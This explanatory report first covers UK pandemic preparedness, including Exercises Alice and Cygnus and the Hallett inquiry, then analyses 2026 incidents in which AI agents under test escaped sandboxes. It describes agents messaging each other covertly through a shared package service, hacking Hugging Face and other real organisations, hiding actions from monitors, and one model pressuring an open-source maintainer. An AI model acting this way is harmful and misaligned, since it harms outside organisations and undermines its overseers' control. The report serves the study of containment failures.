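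Preparation for even the small scenario was weaker than the assessments suggested. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan but never received it. She found only interim plans by public health agencies, one for SARS from 2003 and one for MERS from 2014, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

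### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016, health officials held Exercise Alice to test how England would handle a large outbreak of MERS. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants wanted to know how South Korea had contained MERS the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed isolating people in hotels and whether the law allowed officials to restrict movement.

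Exercise Alice produced twelve actions, including a diagnostic test with a plan to scale up its production, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It completed neither the briefing paper nor the quarantine work, and it suspended a separate study of quarantine in East Asia because staff had other priorities. In September 2020 the department conceded that a better understanding of the Asian response might have led it to build testing systems earlier. Local councils could not press for the work because their national association did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

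Exercise Cygnus was much larger. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), more than 950 people took part over three days in October 2016. They responded to a simulated influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers set the exercise in the seventh week of the pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the disease early.

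The exercise still exposed serious problems. The report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Its 22 detailed lessons covered matters such as care for people discharged early from hospital and the handling of large numbers of dead. During the exercise, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, to approve removing every patient from intensive care in order to save more lives overall. He refused, and officials wrote new rules on who should make such decisions.

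In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed the results and nearly found the gap in the risk assessment. It asked for plans based on pandemics with different characteristics. It also asked officials to consider "more radical measures" against transmission, and whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was set up the following month to carry out the work, but its plan included none of the three requests.

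The ministers' committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the civil service was preparing for a possible no-deal Brexit. Brexit explains only part of the delay. The board had planned to finish in early 2018, and in August 2017 the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had already warned that the health department was not providing enough staff.

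By Hallett's count, 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, and officials had not completed any part of about six of them. Yet in October 2020 the government told Parliament that it had accepted all 22 and acted on each (Parallel Parliament, 2020). The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* also says that the government took forward actions on every recommendation. These statements fit Hallett's count only if acting on a lesson includes starting a task or putting it in a plan.

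Most of the list was about coping with mass illness, so completing it would have done more to help hospitals and care homes than to slow the virus. The neglected actions from Exercise Alice mattered more for mass testing and quarantine.

### What the Inquiry found

Hallett concluded in her July 2024 report that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She found that SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, even on the scale of a pandemic, and so rejected several witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event too unusual to foresee. She blamed the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat for leaving this risk out of pandemic planning.

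Some people had seen problems with the method. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the risk assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent emergencies. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014 and told the Inquiry that he had begun "to sound like a broken record". In March 2017 a board overseeing the next assessment agreed that using it to support decisions on prevention was admirable, but added that this "should not reduce the agility of the document".

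Officials also assessed risks one at a time. In July 2019 Walport's successor, Patrick Vallance, warned the secretariat that its method did not adequately capture how one risk could cause or worsen another. The head of the secretariat agreed to explore this, but Covid-19 arrived six months later. Nobody had assessed the harm that a pandemic response such as lockdown might do. A government board noted in 2022 that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25 per cent fall in economic output between February and April 2020, and called its absence from the assessments "a significant gap".

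Planning also left out long-term risks. Before Covid-19, improvements in the nation's health had slowed, the gap between rich and poor had widened, and hospitals were running close to full capacity. These conditions made any epidemic more dangerous, but planners judged vulnerability mainly by age and existing illness. Two specialists in health inequality examined the papers from a sample of 12 exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

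Hallett attributes part of the failure to groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Ten witnesses, including the former prime minister David Cameron, gave a similar explanation, and two others rejected it. Hallett concedes that the word on its own only describes an outcome.

The health department set the agenda of the committee that advised it on new respiratory viruses. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee, said the department's tasks left members no time to consider the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. Under this arrangement, even scientists who worried about coronaviruses would have produced advice on influenza. Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired the committee until 2017, defended the arrangement and thought advisers should answer the questions they were given. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, preferred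 to leave them about a fifth of their time for questions the government had not asked. Whitty's approach seems better, since the department could hardly ask about a hazard it had overlooked.

Outside praise made the consensus harder to question. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second in the world overall and first for responding rapidly to an epidemic.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* sets out Hallett's ten recommendations in full. They include planning for several scenarios of each kind of risk, considering prevention as well as consequences, and analysing how risks combine. Hallett also recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, red teams from outside government to challenge its plans, and an independent statutory body to advise on the country's preparations and assess them. Government departments had previously assessed themselves,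 and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat did not know how well prepared they were.

### The case for planning around influenza

The planners were right to put influenza first. It had caused three pandemics in the 20th century, from which officials derived a 3 per cent chance of another each year. Experts throughout the Western world considered it the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. There was also a medical reason to expect contact tracing to work better against SARS than against influenza. Influenza spreads quickly, often before people feel ill, whereas people with SARS were most infectious after they developed symptoms.

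Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. In her view, the scenarios were meant to identify capabilities that the government could quickly adapt, and her staff lacked the capacity to prepare many pandemic scenarios. George Osborne, a former chancellor, said that as far as he knew, no Western finance ministry had planned for a whole population staying at home for months.

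Some of the preparations were still useful for Covid-19. In 2020, officials based emergency legislation on a pandemic influenza bill they had drafted after Cygnus. According to the health department's most senior official, the country as a whole never ran out of protective equipment, although some places ran short. Brexit planning also left the government with larger stocks of medicines, better knowledge of supply chains and about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy.

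Hammond was right that a separate plan for every disease would be wasteful, and Vallance made much the same point. But a list of adaptable capabilities can omit any that its underlying scenarios don't require. The influenza scenario required hospital beds, vaccines and mortuaries on a large scale, and the SARS scenario required contact tracing on a small one, so neither gave planners a reason to prepare for large-scale contact tracing. Adding a scenario for a severe respiratory disease that tracing and isolation could slow would have filled that gap without overwhelming Hammond's staff.

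South Korea had made such preparations. After its MERS outbreak, it built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing rapidly, and it used them in January 2020. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the outbreak had given South Korea a much stronger reason to spend the money. But in 2016 British officials had asked for a paper on South Korea's experience.

### Changes since the pandemic

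The government began to change the risk assessment before Hallett reported. The 2022 edition included more general scenarios for pandemics and other new diseases, along with guidance on vulnerable groups. Hallett welcomed both, but noted that the new edition did not appear to deal with connections between risks.

In its formal reply of January 2025, the UK government (2025) accepted that "the country was not as prepared as it should have been". It broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations but avoided committing to the one she had called the most important, an independent statutory body (Markson, 2025). That April the minister responsible, McFadden (2025), wrote to Hallett that a review of national resilience would address how to bring in more independent scrutiny. Hallett had also wanted the Cabinet Office, instead of a single lead department, to take charge of preparing for emergencies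 that affect the whole country. In December 2025 the health minister Ashley Dalton (2025) confirmed that the government still used lead departments.

The national exercise, Pegasus, took place that autumn. Its three main days, between 18 September and 30 October, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new disease, according to the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament (2025). Participants could therefore practise the early stages that Cygnus had skipped. All government departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners took part. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that, in an earlier rehearsal, 17 local planning groups had complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. Pegasus again used a single disease, although the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) states that the lessons will apply to others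 and that the government is planning for a range of scenarios.

In March 2026 the government replaced the 2011 influenza strategy with one for pandemics in general. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* lists services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, bigger stocks of testing supplies, and a draft law covering "all pandemic hazards" instead of influenza alone. These would fill the largest gaps of 2020, but the government had not yet built the services or drafted the law when it published the strategy.

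Hallett had asked the government to publish a report within three months of each exercise. A recovery phase of Pegasus was due in summer 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), and the government planned to publish the full findings that winter, more than a year after the three main exercise days.

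## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: one shared service behind many separate tests

AI companies often test a model by running thousands of copies at once, each in its own sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing model copies separately when about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private code repositories. The copies could work together because their sandboxes all used the same internal service to install software.

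### What the tests assumed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to break in. The models worked as agents, which could run programs and work for long periods without human direction. OpenAI wanted to measure their maximum capability, so it switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with dangerous hacking. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, but most of the attack came from a research model that it did not plan to release.

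OpenAI assumed that these agents could not reach the internet and that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. The company had monitors, which are AI systems that read an agent's reasoning and actions and raise an alarm, but none ran on the July tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitors on frontier models in use internally and on frontier training runs. It considered these the highest-risk work because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

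Some evidence supported this ranking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its current system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

But in the ranking, isolation counted as a reason to expect little risk. If the isolation failed, ExploitGym was among the most dangerous things OpenAI did, because it involved telling capable models to break into software without the usual safeguards. OpenAI had left out the safeguards to get an accurate measurement, and apparently left out the monitors because an isolated test seemed safe, so isolation was the only protection left.

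### One service and two kinds of isolation

Agents often need to install software packages. To let them do so without internet access, OpenAI hosted a package service called Artifactory on its own network. The service could reach the internet because it had to download the packages. Many runs used it, all with the same login.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, later sent three researchers to OpenAI to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that, as they understood it, the service was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents left notes in it for one another and exploited its previously unknown flaws to reach the internet.

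Like the flood in the two-generator example, this one service could undo both kinds of isolation in every run that used it. Giving each agent its own sandbox did not prevent this, just as adding a third generator would not have prevented the flood.

The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because flooded generators only fail together, while agents in contact can combine what they find. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making any one of them. A single agent has a 1 in a million chance of making all three. Among 1,000 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 1,000. If those agents share their discoveries, the attack needs only one agent to make each discovery, and the chance of success rises to over 99.9 per cent.

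The actual agents pooled their work. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, divided up tasks and passed on credentials. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

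Most of the agents in the attack were also copies of one model, so, like generators of the same make, they were probably prone to the same behaviour. OpenAI trained that model in May and June, when agents in training were already using the package service to communicate. OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run, and that training had reinforced them.

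### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 per cent). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 were probably just very hard. Others were impossible because nobody could have broken in through the specified weakness. ExploitGym's creators had said that a fraction of the tasks might be like this. An agent with an impossible task could only fail or cheat, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. The company had also let some of them reason for far longer than its public products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. These conditions, and the lack of an approved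 way to stop, made the test's design a hazard in itself.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how the test generated its answers. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

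It would have been enough for a risk assessment to predict that agents with impossible tasks would look for a way around their restrictions, and OpenAI had evidence for this two months earlier. Expecting an assessment to predict that chain of reasoning would be unreasonable.

### Signs from May to July

The first signs came from training runs. On 8 May an agent could not reach the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, and it tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the package service. On 12 May another agent left a note in the service asking for a protein database file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The table follows the account in OpenAI's technical report.

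| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, then rebuilt the service and removed the shared login |
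| 7 July | | Resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Responders investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

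OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But one team had seen signs of it in late May, and the responders on 27 June had recognised that agents were using the package service as an improvised message board. In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

Without those facts, the outage looked like an ordinary security problem, and OpenAI treated it as one. It blocked the known flaw, reported it to the service's developer and restored the service. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect. Someone who had seen all the evidence would have known that agents in different runs had been misusing the same service for nearly two months, and might have asked whether separate tests should share it. As it was, agents were back on the internet by the early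 hours of 8 July.

OpenAI then took eleven days to notice. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and on 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July came from a conventional security tool that had detected the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. That activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

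### Two investigations

OpenAI and the outside researchers published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI blamed the models' behaviour on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assigned goals.

The incident is hard to describe as rare, because the conditions behind it were correlated, like mortgage defaults. Impossible tasks kept agents working, long work led them to the message board, and the messages there recruited more agents. Other companies had seen similar behaviour too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a METR report in May 2026 had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes. OpenAI had contributed information to that report. The July attack was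 a known class of hazard on a new scale.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI already had both safeguards in July but did not use them in these tests.

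OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it says they "should have".

The outside review cannot settle that question. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly using AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July and could redact anything that was not already public, although the researchers say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or the earlier incidents in training. It is therefore good evidence about the agents, but the account of which staff knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI itself.

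### A rogue model or a weak design

News reports widely described the models as having gone rogue. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that this description draws some criticism away from the company. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), he points out that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the models were following a prompt. The research firm Forrester similarly criticises the engineering, because OpenAI relied on the sandbox's boundary while running models it had explicitly pushed to overcome obstacles.

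By contrast, the newsletter Transformer calls the incident a textbook case of loss of control and of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly ordinary when it is not.

Cools is right about who made the decisions, but "following a prompt" does not describe what happened very well. OpenAI had asked for attacks on test software, but nobody had asked for an attack on another company. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Others refused to join, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome.

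For hazard assessment, though, the engineering criticism matters more. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how well its models could break through security. A test with that purpose has to allow for the possibility that they are very good at it, whatever their motives. Even an assessor who doubted that a model could go rogue could have asked what would happen if it attacked the one service it could reach.

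In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The agents in the July incident found several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer knew about, so no list of known weaknesses would have included them.

### New controls

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, removed the package service from the environment where it runs agents, and on 25 July stopped all work with the research model. It then rebuilt its research systems so that a single compromised run or service should not be able to open a path to the internet.

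OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI did so partly because of the incident and partly because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its frontier safety framework, the company's published rules on severe risks.

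The monitors now had to cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. OpenAI also changed the rule for responders, who now had 30 minutes after a very serious alert to establish that it was false and were otherwise expected to pause the run. Under that rule, the response to the 27 June alert might well have been different, since the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

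OpenAI tested the monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the replay is weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of incident.

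### The September breach

A fairer test came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached the live internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. Its task was to identify a person from biographical clues. The search tool OpenAI provided returned unrelated results, so the agent sent questions to a public chatbot. As in May, an agent tried to get around the restrictions after it could not complete a task with the tools it had.

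The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, although the rule announced in August seems to have called for a pause within 30 minutes.

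OpenAI had a safety case for this work, a structured argument that it was acceptably safe. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but monitoring did not fail at the same time, so OpenAI learned of the problem from its own monitors in minutes instead of days. The agent acted as it did even though training had correctly penalised that behaviour, which is a reason not to rely on penalties alone.

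OpenAI halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that the improvements made after July had not been enough. During the pause, which lasted until 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the sandboxes, and it repaired the previously unknown gaps they found. When training resumed, the frontier models no longer had access to the live internet.

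A wider review of the past activity of OpenAI's models showed that they had affected other outside organisations besides Hugging Face. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI had taken weeks to disclose a similar incident on a German wiki, and TechRadar quotes the company's explanation that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Companies could decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. Meta reported smaller ones, as did Anthropic, which also reviewed its own tests.

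By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with tools and had added staged reviews and further safety cases. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

However, nearly all of OpenAI's work with agents now shares the same monitors. In a pilot check, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in the company's systems, one of which let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring (The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*). OpenAI says it has closed them all. Automated reviewers may also be too easily persuaded. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk said the AI tools his team used to read the July transcripts were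 "very credulous" and were often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were examining.

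## Safety tests that reached real systems: Anthropic, its contractor and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package service to reach the internet, but Anthropic's Claude models had an open connection. Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during four cybersecurity tests whose targets were supposed to be imaginary. Irregular, a start-up contractor, had built all four tests. Its tests also let models from OpenAI, Meta and Google reach real systems.

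### Imaginary targets

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario, such as an attack on a made-up company, and has to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic uses these exercises before releasing a model to learn how dangerous its hacking skills could be. The company leaves out the safeguards that would normally block such attacks, for the same reason OpenAI did in ExploitGym.

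Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that such tests can seem low-risk because "nothing inside them is real". An attack on an imaginary company harms nobody. But keeping the model away from real computers depended on the network settings, not the made-up company name, and those settings were wrong.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. It blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says that neither company knew about it until late July. A source gave a slightly different account in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), saying that the access was there to make the tests realistic but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*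 calls the access unintentional, but argues that realistic tests sometimes need it. Either way, someone could probably have found the open connection by trying to reach a public website from the test machines before the first run.

In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

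### Four incidents

The table follows the fuller account that Anthropic published in September. Opus and Mythos are families of Claude models.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | Used up its computing allowance |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in one run, copied user data and deleted an account | Lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
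| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Recognised the company as real and stopped |

The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, which would have given a monitor plenty of time to intervene. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action but did not publish the package that outside systems installed until about its 1,400th.

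In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after running into trouble with its assigned task. Opus 4.7 had attacked the intended target about 1,800 times without finding the flag. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, determined that the task had become impossible and tried to end the test. The command for doing so did not work, and the model tried seven more times.

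OpenAI's agents had also faced impossible tasks without an approved way to stop. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run from the point where the target disappeared, adding a working command for giving up and a promise of no penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns. The replays covered only one run, but they suggest that a simple safeguard might have prevented at least one of the incidents.

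### A review prompted by someone else's accident

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations. It could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything.

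Anthropic responded much better to another organisation's accident than TEPCO did when it reviewed the Blayais flood. It also searched broadly, looking for any test in which Claude might have reached the internet, not just for escapes like the one at OpenAI, and so it found a different kind of failure.

The Anthropic review covered 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500. Someone who read a random 1 per cent of the transcripts would have had about a 94 per cent chance of missing all six.

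Irregular says such incidents are hard to detect because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, most of them legitimate. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. These facts explain why a monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour would struggle, but they explain less convincingly why the open connection was missed. In a test that should have no internet access, any traffic to a public address is a warning sign, whether or not it looks like an attack.

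The first review was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the review had missed. They included the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January. The earliest previously known incident was in April.

Anthropic attributes the omission to its reliance on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts. It used the agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The review could find incidents only in the runs on its list. Preparing the records for METR, an outside organisation, exposed the omission before METR had investigated anything.

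Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That is fairly reassuring, although Claude is not an ideal judge of its own transcripts. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The larger search did find the incident, but Anthropic already knew about it.

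### One contractor, four developers

The affected developers learned of the problem sooner than the public did. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, and says it had notified all the developers by the end of the month.

| Developer | What its models did in Irregular's tests | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents involving outside organisations | 30 July, with the fourth in September |
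| OpenAI | Broke into a real website and used credentials for it | 4 August |
| Meta | Broke into a real website and altered its database | 5 August |
| Google | Entered the systems of three organisations | 18 September |

Google's incident happened in May. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* reports that the company's Gemini model mistook the three websites for part of the test, and that Google says the model stopped in each case. Google had judged that the incident did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the developers separately disclosed what Irregular regards as one issue. Someone reading the news in August could have known about three companies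 with similar problems but not the fourth.

Models from several developers attacked the same real website after mistaking it for their target. Irregular had invented a company for one scenario, and its background check had not revealed that the name matched a real domain. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the site that Anthropic suspects other AI models had created.

Irregular traces the issue to this single scenario, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and the fourth came from another challenge in the same environment. The unlucky name therefore explains only some of the harm, and the open connection was the fault common to all four incidents.

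Sharing a contractor makes this kind of error correlated across developers. If four developers each use a different contractor, and each contractor has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaving a connection open, the chance that all four developers are exposed at once is about 6 in a million. If they share one contractor, that chance rises to 5 per cent, even though the average number of exposed developers is the same.

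None of the four customers caught the mistake until Anthropic's review, though each had a chance to. Anthropic, at least, had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to contain its models. Sharing a contractor did help with the repair, because Irregular could fix the environment once and warn every customer. If the developers had used four contractors with the same weakness, each would have had to find it separately.

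It was also unclear who was responsible for checking. In a letter about Meta's incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned Meta's own containment, monitoring and rules for reducing safeguards, although the misconfiguration was Irregular's. This seems fair, since Meta decided which model to hand over and on what terms. Anthropic similarly says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

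Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor preventing such access was a matter of "basic control measures". Anthropic now asks every outside group that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check that the test environment is sealed before each evaluation. They must also confirm that the task is solvable and run a monitor that can end the test. Tests that need internet access require a separate arrangement.

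### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in late July. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The developers' cyber safeguards were off, as in the other tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

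On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had considered the risk of giving models internet access. It judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models, but admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

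The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Open internet access therefore let one company's model build on the misconduct of another's.

AISI had also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

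On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published deeper analyses of the attack on the open-source project. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when AISI edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful, then went ahead.

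Anthropic's replays suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this. It began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its generally available models would have flagged the behaviour. AISI focused more on how widespread the problem might be, because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had taken similar unauthorised actions in a range of simulated tests. Both findings can hold, because a model can be much worse than others in one situation without being the only one to misbehave. AISI cautioned that it had studied only cybersecurity tests, and that models may act differently when they think they are in a simulation.

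### Anthropic changes its assessment

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, and it thought they had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

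By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now saw two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing its task.

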